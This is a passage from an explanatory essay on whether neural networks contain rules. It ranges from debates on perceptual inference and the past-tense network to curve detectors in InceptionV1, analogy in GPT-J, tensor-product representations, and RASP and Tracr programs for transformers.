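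Orlandi accepts that the visual system has tendencies that match Bayesian priors but regards them as biases, meaning features that make some transitions more likely than others. These biases don't seem to act as premises, they have no use outside perception, and contrary evidence doesn't remove them. Bayesian models also fit the activity of retinal cells in salamanders, so the fact that a Bayesian model fits a system well can't establish that the system reasons.

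In a review of Orlandi's book *The Innocent Eye*, Michael Rescorla replies that an explanation doesn't fail just because it leaves something else unexplained. A physicist can explain a planet's acceleration by the force on it before explaining the force. Rescorla's more important argument is that experience changes priors in ways that Bayesian models can describe. In one experiment, spending time in surroundings with an unusual light direction altered people's prior that light comes from above. In another, experimenters made stiffness correlate with brightness, and stiffer objects then looked brighter. If the visual system has priors, a changed prior explains the changed perception. Rescorla thinks Orlandi can say only that the wiring has changed.

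A single unit can satisfy much of what both Orlandi and Rescorla want. In logarithmic form, Bayes's rule adds the evidence for bumps over hollows to the log prior odds, so a unit that receives the evidence as input can carry the prior in its threshold. With prior odds of 4 to 1 for bumps, it should answer "bumps" whenever the input is above −log 4. That number, which engineers also call a bias, does not function as a statement about lighting within the unit, so the unit fits Orlandi's description. But shifting the threshold changes the answer for every image near the borderline in the way Bayes's rule predicts, which is what Rescorla wants from a real prior. An interpretability researcher who found such a threshold would have good evidence for an instantiated rule, however philosophers classified it.

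Philosophers also disagree about whether this process is inference. Ludwig and Munroe argue that inference requires a subject who takes the premises to support the conclusion. The person doesn't do this in early vision, so some smaller agent inside her would have to. If that agent's abilities depend on still smaller agents, the explanation never ends. If its abilities can be explained without them, Ludwig and Munroe see no reason not to explain the person's perception that way from the start. Alex Kiefer's *Literal Perceptual Inference* defends the opposite view, that perception is inference by the person, sometimes unconscious. He argues that the structure of the representations involved doesn't in general distinguish inference from association. If he is right, finding weights and activations instead of sentences in a network doesn't rule out inference, though it does rule out Rock's version,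 in which the visual system consults a stored law.

### Reports that depend on inference without resulting from it

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used "noninferential" in a different sense, for observation reports such as "That's red". Brandom, in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, explains Sellars's view with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot and a human observer are both reliably disposed to respond differently to different stimuli, as is a piece of iron, which rusts in some environments and not in others. But the parrot doesn't grasp what follows from its words. It doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured", following from "scarlet", or excluding "green".

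The observer doesn't infer that the apple is red, and in that sense her report is noninferential. But it counts as a report only because she can use it as a premise and defend it with reasons, so its content depends on inference. Someone could accept both Hatfield's claim, which is about the process that leads to a percept, and Sellars's, which is about what makes a response an application of a concept.

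Sellars also explained how speakers come to respond reliably without consulting rules. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, distinguishes two kinds of rule in Sellars's account. A rule of action specifies what someone should do, and a child can't obey one about the word "red" before she understands it. A rule of criticism specifies how things ought to be, for example that English speakers ought to respond to red apples with "red apple". Adults who know this rule correct the child until her responses fit it. Sellars called the result pattern-governed behaviour, in which the child's responses show the pattern because other people reinforced it, and she need not intend it.

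Training a classifier is similar in one respect. People label pictures according to their concept of a dog, and training brings the network's answers into line with those labels. Because training causes the agreement, this is more than bare conformity. But the same training could produce either separate states or shared ones, as with Evans's two speakers, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it has.

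### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Researchers have done this in most detail for curve detectors, a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. The network's training labels named objects, such as breeds of dog. These labels can make the final answers pattern-governed, but no trainer applied a rule about curves to the intermediate neurons.

Olah and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to identify the neurons as curve detectors. They began with a random image and adjusted it to excite one neuron as much as possible, which produced curves in a particular orientation. The photographs that excited the neuron most also contained such curves, as did artificial drawings that excited it. When they rotated an image that activated one detector, that detector's response faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. They also found that neurons in later layers used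 the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and rounded surfaces.

Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined these neurons more closely in *Curve Detectors*. Each neuron responded less as a curve turned away from its preferred orientation, and together the neurons covered all orientations. Brightness, texture and colour made little difference to their responses, and they fired at only about 10% of the positions in an image. These results establish what the neurons respond to over a wide range of inputs, but alone they do not rule out a large collection of unrelated templates.

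The weights provide the evidence about mechanism. Olah and colleagues describe how a curve detector receives input from neurons in the previous layer that respond to shorter, cruder curves. Its positive weights lie along the arc it detects, and at each point they come from early detectors whose preferred direction matches the arc's tangent there. Early detectors for curves that bend the opposite way have negative weights, so they inhibit the later neuron. Detectors for other orientations have much the same pattern, rotated.

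This gives a short description of many weights. If each layer had detectors for eight orientations, there would be 64 pairs of early and later detectors. If the weights depended only on the difference between the two orientations, eight sets would describe all 64 pairs, apart from the rotation. Unlike the shoe explanation, this description also shows which simpler properties the neuron combines and how.

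Cammarata's group then tested whether they could build working curve detectors from this description. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they set the weights of a small artificial network by hand, without training, and compared its curve neurons with InceptionV1's on artificial curves. The two sets of neurons responded similarly across a range of sizes and orientations. If the description had left out something essential to detecting these curves, the copy should have responded differently. But the match was only approximate, and it doesn't establish that every weight in the original belongs to the pattern. InceptionV1 also has to detect curves in photographs, where a curve may be the edge of a shadow or a fold in fur.

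Curve detectors are an obvious thing to look for, so researchers might have found them because they expected to. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports a family of 15 neurons that nobody had predicted, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. This contrast often marks the boundary between an object in focus and a blurred background. The network can respond to the contrast without the concept of spatial frequency, just as early vision works without the physics of reflectance.

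Later work suggests that single neurons were not quite the right units. Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of directions, with a penalty that keeps most directions inactive on any one input. In the two deepest of these layers, the autoencoders had eight times as many directions as the layer had units. They recovered curve detectors that the earlier inventory had missed because they were spread over several neurons. These detectors filled gaps between the known orientations, and some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to contribute to interpretable features. The result makes the curve family look more regular, although the penalty also favours directions that are easy to interpret.

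### The grade of rule in a curve detector

The curve detectors are good evidence of an instantiated rule, because the proposed rule describes both the weights and the behaviour, and weights set according to it reproduce the behaviour. There is no evidence of an explicit rule, since no part of InceptionV1 stores a definition of a curve and looks it up. This working example supports Hatfield's main point.

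The result of Davies's test is more complicated and depends on the range of cases. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Changing one weight of a curve detector changes how it responds everywhere, so the shared weights are a causal common factor for all positions. But engineers built this sharing into the architecture, and they built in none for orientation. The detector for each orientation has its own incoming weights, so somebody could damage one and leave the others working. The general rule that a curve is a series of matching tangents therefore describes a family of similar mechanisms, and no single state in the network accounts for all of them. Training seems to have produced nearly the same solution repeatedly, probably because photographs contain curves at every angle.

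It is also unclear whether the detectors represent curves. Orlandi reserves the word "representation" for states that can be wrong, guide action and have some independence from what is present, and treats early visual states as mere detectors. Interpretability researchers usually call such states features without requiring all three properties. The possibility of error still matters in practice, because if a neuron represents whatever activates it, its response can never be wrong and nobody could find an exception to the rule. The later neurons that use curve detectors to find circles and spirals provide an independent standard, since a detector's response to something straight would cause errors in finding those shapes.

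Early vision is a favourable case for finding such rules because curves have a simple geometry, the relevant evidence lies close together in the image, and the architecture already treats all positions alike. Hatfield limits his argument to sense perception and says that connectionists have yet to explain concepts and object recognition. Language adds the requirement that Sellars described. A model that labels red things correctly might, like the parrot, lack the concept, and testing for the concept means testing what the model treats as following from "red" and as excluded by it. A reasoning system also has to combine the same parts in new arrangements, which a curve detector does not. Fodor and Pylyshyn centred their 1988 attack on connectionism on this demand. Bradshaw (1991), in *Connectionism and the Specter of Representationalism*, treats that attack as a continuation of their campaign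 against Gibson, since both defended the view that the mind computes with inner symbols.

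## The dispute over rules in early connectionist models

Much of the late-1980s argument about inner symbols concerned a small network that put English verbs into the past tense. Children seem to learn a rule for this. At first they use a few verbs correctly, such as "came" and "went". Later they begin to say "comed" and "goed", although the adults around them don't. They also add "-ed" to invented verbs, so a child taught the verb "rick" will tend to say "ricked". Over several years they recover the irregular forms but keep adding "-ed" to new verbs.

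### The past-tense network

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that goes through stages similar to children's without storing a rule. They argued against the view that the mind stores rules of grammar as statements that only its language machinery can read. They compared their alternative to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and the wax contains no statement of the rule. Hatfield makes much the same case for perception.

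The network's input is an unordered set of active units, so units for single sounds could not distinguish "pat" from "tap". Rumelhart and McClelland therefore described each sound together with its neighbours. "Came", for example, becomes the triples start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds there would be 42,875 triples, even without those that include a word boundary, so they used broader classes of sound. One unit responds to any vowel between two consonants of the class that includes k and m. The network has 460 such input units for the verb's present form and 460 output units for its past form. Every input unit connects to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights.

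All the weights start at zero. An output unit becomes more likely to turn on as its weighted sum rises above its threshold. Training corrects the weights after each error, much as it did for the AND unit.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on the larger list for 190 more rounds. In the first ten rounds, the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs. Its performance on the common irregular verbs fell when they added the new ones. To identify its errors, they compared the strength of the correct past tense, such as "gave", with the strengths of "gived" and "gaved". The regularised forms were stronger from about round 11 to round 30, but the correct forms were much stronger by round 200.

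A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why this happens. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8, which gives 18 patterns. The rule is to copy the first two active units to the output and to switch 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Training began with only the exception and one regular pattern, and after 20 exposures the network got each output unit right about 90% of the time. Training then continued on all 18 patterns. After ten exposures to the full set, the weights mostly reflected the regular pattern, and the network wrongly switched the 7 in 1-4-7. After 500, it handled the exception correctly nearly every time, because units 1 and 4 had developed strong connections that favoured output 7 over output 8. The same weights hold both the rule and the exception, with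 no separate store for exceptions.

The harder test used 86 verbs that were not in the network's training data, 72 of them regular. For 48 of the regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only response strong enough to count. For another 12 it appeared alongside a wrong form, for six only wrong forms appeared, and for the last six no response was strong enough. The network never produced the wrong version of the regular ending, such as a "d" sound where English has a "t" sound. For some new irregular verbs it produced the correct form, including "wept" and "clung", next to "weeped" and "clinged". But it gave "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", which are unlike any mistake a person would make. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that young children don't follow the rule perfectly either. In a 1958 experiment, children gave the regular ending to invented verbs only 51% of the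 time.

### Pinker and Prince's objections and the replies

Two years later, Pinker and Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. Some of their objections concern the coding of words into triples. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight. Both contain exactly the same triples, so the network couldn't tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" share no triples, although they sound alike and such swaps are common in the history of languages ("bird" was once "brid"). The coding also lets the network learn to reverse every word as easily as to copy it, but no human language forms words by reversal.

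These objections are much weaker now, because transformers have a separate vector for each position and don't need this coding. Pinker and Prince had a deeper objection, which applies to any network trained on the past tense alone. The regular ending sounds like "t" in "walked", "d" in "jogged" and "id" in "patted", depending on the last sound of the verb. The same three variants appear in participles and in adjectives made from nouns, such as "hooked", "horned" and "one-handed". Plurals and possessives show a parallel pattern with "s", "z" and "iz". Linguists can explain all of this with one set of rules that attaches the endings and a second set that adjusts the sounds throughout English. If each ending had its own network, each network would have to learn the adjustment separately, and nothing would explain why they all learned the same one.

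In Davies's terms, Pinker and Prince were asking for a causal common factor that covers many kinds of word. The past-tense network can't have one because its weights contain nothing about plurals or adjectives. A language model trains on all of these, so it could have such a factor. Researchers could look for an internal state that controls the "t" sound in "walked" and check whether it also affects the adjective "hooked".

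Pinker and Prince also objected that the network's input contains only sounds. "Ring" and "wring" sound identical, so the network can't give "rang" for one and "wrung" for the other. They rejected the network as an explanation of children's errors too. It began making such errors when 410 verbs were added to its training at once, after the tenth round. Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that this exaggerated the change in a child's experience, though they thought a child's vocabulary does grow explosively at some point.

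Later researchers built networks with a hidden layer and varied the number and frequency of the verbs in training. A symbolic learning program then outperformed existing networks on unseen verbs, until a better network overtook it. McClelland and Patterson shifted the argument to how people behave. They argued that if people use a symbolic rule, children should acquire the regular past tense suddenly, and a verb's sound and meaning should not affect how they apply it. If they learn as networks do, the change should be gradual, and both sound and meaning should matter. McClelland and Patterson concluded that the evidence favours the networks on each point. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won, but found that the debate had shifted language research towards the statistical structure of language.

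A contest over unseen verbs tests only conformity to a rule. Comparing outputs is more informative when rules and rival mechanisms predict different answers.

### Made-up adjectives in a language model

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) examines how GPT-J, an older language model, turns English adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. GPT-J's training text is public, so Hofmann and colleagues could train two simpler models on the same adjectives and nouns.

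One of these models learns rules, such as adding "-ity" to adjectives in "-tive", and ranks them by how reliable they have been. The other works by analogy, comparing a new adjective with similar-sounding stored ones and choosing its noun ending based on theirs. Each model had one version that counted every known word once and another that counted every occurrence, which gave common words more influence. Hofmann's group made up 50 adjectives for each adjective ending, checked that none appeared in GPT-J's training text, and recorded whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the "-ity" or the "-ness" noun. The percentages below show how often each model agreed with GPT-J, averaged over 12 prompts.

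| Adjective ending | Rules, words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

For example, both rule models add "-ity" to the made-up adjective "pepulative", following the rule for "-tive". The analogy model that counts each word once also chooses "-ity", because most known adjectives in "-lative" take it. But "pepulative" closely resembles "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The analogy model that counts every occurrence therefore chooses "-ness", and so does GPT-J.

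Hofmann and colleagues concluded that their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J forms these nouns by rule, but the table alone doesn't show that. For "-able" and "-ish", the rule and analogy models always make the same prediction. For "-ive", the best analogy model beat the best rule model by only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The best analogy model had a clear advantage for "-ous", but it still disagreed with GPT-J on nearly 30% of the words, and the version of the analogy model that counts each word once did worst of all. GPT-J seems to rely heavily on how often particular words appeared in its training data, but this comparison doesn't identify the mechanism.

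A second test used real adjectives for which the training text contains only one of the two possible nouns. GPT-J's preference for the noun in its training text was stronger when that noun was frequent. This held for every prompt and every adjective ending, even very regular ones such as "-ish", though the effect was smaller where nearly all similar adjectives take the same noun ending. This is strong evidence against a traditional theory that speakers store irregular forms and generate regular ones afresh each time, because on that theory the frequency of a regular form such as "selfishness" shouldn't matter.

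A model could remember "selfishness" and still use a rule for "-ish" words it has never seen. Frequency would then raise its confidence in the familiar noun, but that wouldn't show how it handles invented ones. Hofmann's group mention that a model might memorise examples and generalise only by rules, though they favour a single analogical mechanism. Intervening on the model's internal states could help distinguish the two explanations. If changing one state switched all 50 made-up "-ish" adjectives from "-ness" to "-ity" and left the other endings alone, that would be evidence for a shared rule. If the change had to differ according to each adjective's neighbours, analogy would look more likely.

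People may also do this by analogy. When 22 English speakers judged the made-up adjectives, the analogy model that counts each word once best predicted their majority choices, with 76% agreement for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J matched these choices less often, and the later GPT-4 even less, at 44% and 40%. People seem to discount how often they've met a word when they decide the form of a new one.

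### Systematic thought and structured symbols

The broadest attack on connectionism concerned thought in general, not just word endings. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that mental representations have parts, as sentences do. Their main evidence was that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

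If thoughts are built from symbols, this is easy to explain, because both contain the same three symbols in different arrangements. A network with one unit for each whole thought would have the same weakness as Goodale and Mascarenhas's list of four sentences. It could contain both thoughts, but nothing would explain why it did. Spreading each thought over many units doesn't help by itself, because the pattern for one thought could still exist without the pattern for the other.

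Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain might be a connectionist network at some lower level. Connectionists had themselves pointed out that a network can carry out the operations of an ordinary computer. But Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such a network would only implement the symbolic mind, as circuits implement a program. In their view, if connectionist networks had structured symbols, connectionism was a theory of the hardware, and if they didn't, it left systematic thought unexplained.

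"Mere implementation" sounded like a defeat to psychologists, but it would be very good news for someone trying to understand a trained network, because the network would then contain parts that stand for John, Mary and their roles, with reusable operations on them. Some researchers think they have found pieces of this machinery in language models, including attention heads that they call symbol abstraction heads. However, the argument doesn't establish that any given network has such parts. It starts from the systematicity of human thought, so it applies only to models that show the same systematicity, and a model that handles familiar sentences might still fail on unusual combinations.

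### Hard rules from soft constraints

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, accepted that rules describe much of what people do, but thought they describe it only approximately. In his view, the exact laws apply at a lower level, to units that represent features finer than ordinary concepts. Each connection between these units acts as a soft constraint. A positive weight favours having both units active, but other connections can outweigh it.

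Smolensky distinguished two ways of using knowledge. Scientific laws, legal codes and written instructions are rules in language. People value them because anyone can read them, different people can check that they reach the same conclusion, and beginners can use them. Smolensky attributed following such rules step by step to a conscious rule interpreter. He attributed most skilled behaviour, including fluent speech and expert judgement, to an intuitive processor, which satisfies soft constraints without using rules stated in language. For example, a beginner at chess might recite the rule for how a knight moves, while an expert sees where it can go. Only the conscious interpreter has explicit rules in the sense used so far.

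Rumelhart and McClelland's toy network shows how soft constraints can produce nearly hard rules. After it has learned a single pattern, each of its eight output units receives a sum of +45 if it should be on and −45 if it should be off. A setting called the temperature controls how random the units are, and the probability that a unit turns on is

1 / (1 + e^(−sum / temperature))

At a temperature of 15, each unit is right about 95% of the time, so all eight are right together only about 68% of the time. At a temperature of 5, with the same weights, each unit is right about 99.99% of the time, and all eight are right together about 99.9% of the time. A rule that gives the correct output therefore describes the network roughly at 15 and almost perfectly at 5. Smolensky similarly expected hard rules to characterise people's competence, but thought their actual performance would usually deviate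 from it.

To answer the point about systematic thought, Smolensky also needed a way for a network to represent structure. Adding a vector for John to a vector for Mary gives the same sum whoever loves whom. His solution, the tensor product, multiplies each vector by another vector that stands for its role. Suppose John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), while the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number for John by each number for the lover role gives four activations. Doing the same for Mary in the loved role gives four more, and the network adds the two sets element by element.

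| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary as loved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| "John loves Mary" (the sum) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| "Mary loves John" | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

A later layer can recover the lover by using the lover role as weights. For "John loves Mary", the first two units give 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the last two give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same weights applied to "Mary loves John" give (3, 1), the vector for Mary. The same fixed operation therefore recovers the lover from any sentence coded this way, including one that never appeared in training.

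Recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length 1. If they overlapped by 0.31, like neighbouring features in the pentagon described earlier, recovering the lover from "John loves Mary" would return John plus 0.31 of Mary, or (1.93, 2.31). A later layer could correct this error if there were few possible people, but with many similar names it would sometimes make mistakes.

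Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected this solution in 1990. A written sentence about John contains the word "John", whereas none of the four units contains John, and they didn't think a vector recoverable by calculation has the same causal role as a real part. The solution does better on Davies's test. If Harry is (2, 2), a researcher can replace John with Harry by adding 0.6 to the first unit and 0.8 to the second. The network will then give Harry as the lover and still give Mary as the loved. The same change works in every sentence that has John as the lover, so the component for John qualifies as a causal common factor even though it has no unit to itself.

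The tensor product shows that a network can have systematic structure in a distributed form, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. A network might use this coding for common names and separate patterns for everything else. To answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, a connectionist would then have to explain why training favours the general coding.

### Soft laws and the Syntactic Argument

The philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson drew a more radical conclusion from connectionism. They accepted that thought uses structured representations but denied that exceptionless rules govern what happens to them. Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, explains their view with the generalisation that someone who wants a beer, and believes there is one in the refrigerator, will go to the refrigerator. She won't go if she has a stroke on the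 way, but that exception comes from biology, and every psychological law allows for it. The generalisation also has psychological exceptions, since she won't go if she would rather not miss the conversation or thinks somebody has wired the refrigerator to a bomb.

Most cognitive scientists assumed that a better theory would eventually build the psychological exceptions into the law. Horgan and Tienson thought that no refinement could remove them, so psychology could have only soft laws. Their example was a professional basketball player choosing between a bounce pass and a jump shot. Her choice can depend on her speed, how well she is shooting, where her four teammates and five opponents are, the strengths of each defender, the position of the referees, the time left and the mood of the game. Horgan and Tienson held that nobody could complete this list even in principle, and that most human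 decisions are like this.

However, a law can involve many influences without having exceptions that can't be removed. A weighted sum, for example, can combine thousands of influences with no exceptions. Horgan and Tienson also foresaw an objection, the Syntactic Argument, which Aizawa thinks refutes them. Every unit in a network follows an exact mathematical rule. If the activations represent anything, there must also be rules that specify which pattern represents what. Together, these rules determine how one representation leads to the next.

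Aizawa demonstrates this with a network that has two input units and two output units.

| Input | What it represents | Output | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No dog | 0, 0 | Do not start fleeing |
| 0, 1 | Dog on the right | 1, 1 | Start fleeing |
| 1, 0 | Dog on the left | 1, 1 | Start fleeing |
| 1, 1 | Dogs on both sides | 1, 1 | Start fleeing |

Reading across the rows gives rules about dogs and fleeing, such as "If a dog is on the right, start fleeing". Only damage or outside interference could produce an exception to these rules. The procedure works for any number of units. If the units are random, each rule gives a probability for every output. If a hidden layer also represents something, one set of rules leads from the input to the hidden layer and another from there to the output. This preserves the intermediate steps. Without them, the argument would turn a chess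 player's reasoning into one enormous table from positions to moves.

Horgan and Tienson replied that different patterns can represent the same thing and lead to different outcomes. Suppose the patterns 0, 0 and 0, 1 both represent the absence of a dog, but only one of them makes the network flee. Whether the network flees when no dog is present then depends on a difference that represents nothing about dogs. Aizawa combines the two cases into one rule: "If no dog is present, start fleeing or do not start fleeing."

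The rule has no exceptions only because it allows both outcomes. It keeps Aizawa's claim literally true, but the soft law that the network usually stays put when no dog is present would predict its behavior better, if that law were true. A researcher could do better by examining the two patterns and discovering that 0, 1 had meant "dog on the right" all along. If correcting the interpretation removes the exceptions, the network never had soft laws in Horgan and Tienson's sense. But if the patterns don't differ in any way that can be described in terms of dogs, the exceptions remain.

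### Whether a list counts as a set of rules

Horgan and Tienson had a second reply available, because the Syntactic Argument produces lists that pair every possible input with its output. They had required rules to be tractable, meaning general and systematic enough to make up a computer program, and had said that such a list wouldn't qualify.

Aizawa answers that a list can be a program. Pascal, a programming language, has a CASE statement that specifies what to do for each value of a variable, and standard definitions of an algorithm require only that the instructions be finite. He also doesn't think computational complexity theory can exclude lists, because it measures how fast the work grows as inputs get longer, and a typical network accepts inputs of only one size. Another objection is that a list might need more entries than the brain has neurons, or take longer than a lifetime to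 run. Aizawa replies that a network that fits in the brain and runs in time already does whatever the rules describe. Even if the lists were intractable, they would still be laws without psychological exceptions, so the idea that soft laws govern cognition would fail.

This seems right as an argument against the claim that no exceptionless laws exist. But the reply about the brain shifts between treating the list as a description of what the network does and treating it as an explanation that somebody has to find, write down and use. The description takes up no space in the network, but the written explanation would be very long. The 35 sounds in Rumelhart and McClelland's coding can form more than 52 million five-sound strings. A list with one line for each would be about 250 times as long as a list of the network's 211,600 weights, and it still would not cover six-sound words. Some programs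 that researchers extract from transformers have the same problem because they are exponentially long.

Showing that a network has rules in Aizawa's sense is therefore of very little use for interpretability, because every deterministic network with interpreted inputs and outputs has them, including one that has memorised random answers. The useful question is whether a much shorter description predicts the same behaviour. In the toy network, "copy the first two and switch 7 with 8, except for 1-4-7" replaces 18 lines. English has about 180 irregular verbs by Pinker and Prince's count, but a rule with 180 listed exceptions is still far shorter than a dictionary of past tenses. Since a finite network's exceptions can always be listed, a law about it is soft in practice when that list grows nearly as long as the table the law was supposed to replace.

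The length of a description also depends on its vocabulary. Each unit in the past-tense network stands for a combination of sound features, so the network's 211,600 weights already amount to exact rules about those features, though not about verbs, stems or endings. To describe the network in those terms, a researcher has to interpret the activations, and that interpretation can be complicated too. For example, someone could use a dictionary to label each output pattern "the correct past tense" or "an error", and then state a very short rule about when the network is correct. Most of the information would be in the dictionary, not the rule. A fair comparison has to count the rule, its exceptions and the interpretation together.

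By that measure, "add -ed" is a useful but incomplete description of the past-tense network. It correctly predicts the network's only strong response for 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, and a few more lines would cover the choice between "t", "d" and "id". But a researcher would have to go back to the weights to predict "membled".

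## Programs written for and extracted from small transformers

Researchers have looked for shorter descriptions of trained networks by trying to convert them into programs. They began with recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a vector called the state after each symbol. A finite automaton works in much the same way, but its state is always one of a fixed list. For example, an automaton with two states can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s by switching state at every 1.

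Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, recovered automata from trained networks with an algorithm that learns from queries. To find out whether a string belongs to the language, the algorithm runs it through the network. It also has to check whether its current automaton agrees with the network on every string. Testing them all is impossible, so it compares the automaton with a simplified copy of the network that has only finitely many states. The method worked efficiently even on networks with large state vectors, but it relied on the state that a recurrent network carries from one symbol to the next. A transformer has no such state. It processes all positions in parallel, and its number of steps depends on its layers, not on the length of the string.

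### Writing a program in RASP

Four years later, the same three researchers introduced RASP, a language for transformers, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021). Its variables hold one value for each position in the input. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. A select operation compares pairs of positions and marks which positions each one should draw on, which corresponds to an attention pattern. An aggregate operation then averages the values at the marked positions, which corresponds to an attention head's output.

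This short program finds the commoner letter in a string of a's and b's:

```
value   = 1 if the token is "b", otherwise -1
so_far  = select the positions up to and including this one
average = aggregate(so_far, value)
answer  = "b" if average > 0, "a" if average < 0
```

On the string "abbab", it produces the following values.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | b | a | b |
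| Value | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average so far | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Answer so far | a | tie | b | tie | b |

The output at the last position, b, is the answer for the whole string. Only the aggregate line moves information between positions, so a transformer could do this with one attention head and elementwise operations before and after it. The program doesn't hard-code the length of five, so it works on strings of any length.

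Selection can also depend on content. If each position selects every position with the same token and counts them, "hello" becomes 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. But RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer runs a fixed number of layers.

A RASP program therefore implies how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the implied sizes on eight tasks, and most reached at least 99.5% accuracy. Their program for reversing a string needs two layers, and average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% when they removed one. Their program for sorting also needs two layers, but transformers with one layer still averaged 99.0%. The small alphabet seemed to let these models count how often each token occurred and produce the sorted string from the counts. A trained transformer may thus solve a task by a different program from the one a researcher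 wrote for it.

### Compiling programs into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. It traces which variables depend on which and lists the values each can take. It then turns each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each pair of select and aggregate operations into an attention head. It arranges these parts in layers so that each part's inputs are computed before that part runs, then writes out the weight matrices. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable.

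The main Tracr example calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, 12 of which encode the input. An MLP layer writes 1 to the thirteenth wherever the token is "x", and an attention head writes the average of those values to the fourteenth. We know this network contains the rule because Tracr put it there. Nothing in the network reads the original program, so the rule is instantiated but not explicit.

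Compiled models show what transformer weights can do, and researchers can use them to test interpretability methods because the correct answers are known. But they are poor evidence of what training produces. Lindner and colleagues call them "not necessarily realistic", and few trained models would reserve a dimension for each variable.

Some successful extractions do not show whether ordinary training of an ordinary transformer produces a program. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover RASP code from transformer weights that had been compiled from it. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs computed the right function. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from trained transformers, but these had an architecture designed to make their variables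 discrete and readable.

### Why longer inputs might reveal a program

Indirect evidence comes from length generalisation, or correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. A network trained on strings of up to 50 letters can't have memorised the answers for strings of 150. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed that transformers tend to generalise this way when a short RASP program solves the task for every length. If training favours simple solutions, the simplest one that fits the short strings may be that program, which also works on the long ones.

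The conjecture is plausible only for a restricted language. In the original RASP, a couple of lines can count the 1s in a string and test whether the count is even, but transformers are notoriously bad at this task, called parity. The conjecture therefore uses RASP-L, which leaves out operations that would be hard for transformers to learn. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), nobody knows a RASP-L program for parity, addition or copying arbitrary strings, and transformers have trouble generalizing to longer inputs on all three. This risks some circularity, because a language designed around known successes and failures will fit them.

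C-RASP, a stricter dialect, makes the conjecture precise enough to be shown false. Its programs can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far have some property. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that tasks with C-RASP programs allow length generalisation under an idealised form of learning, which picks the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to a given length. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, this result concerns a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the program when trained on strings of up to 50 letters.

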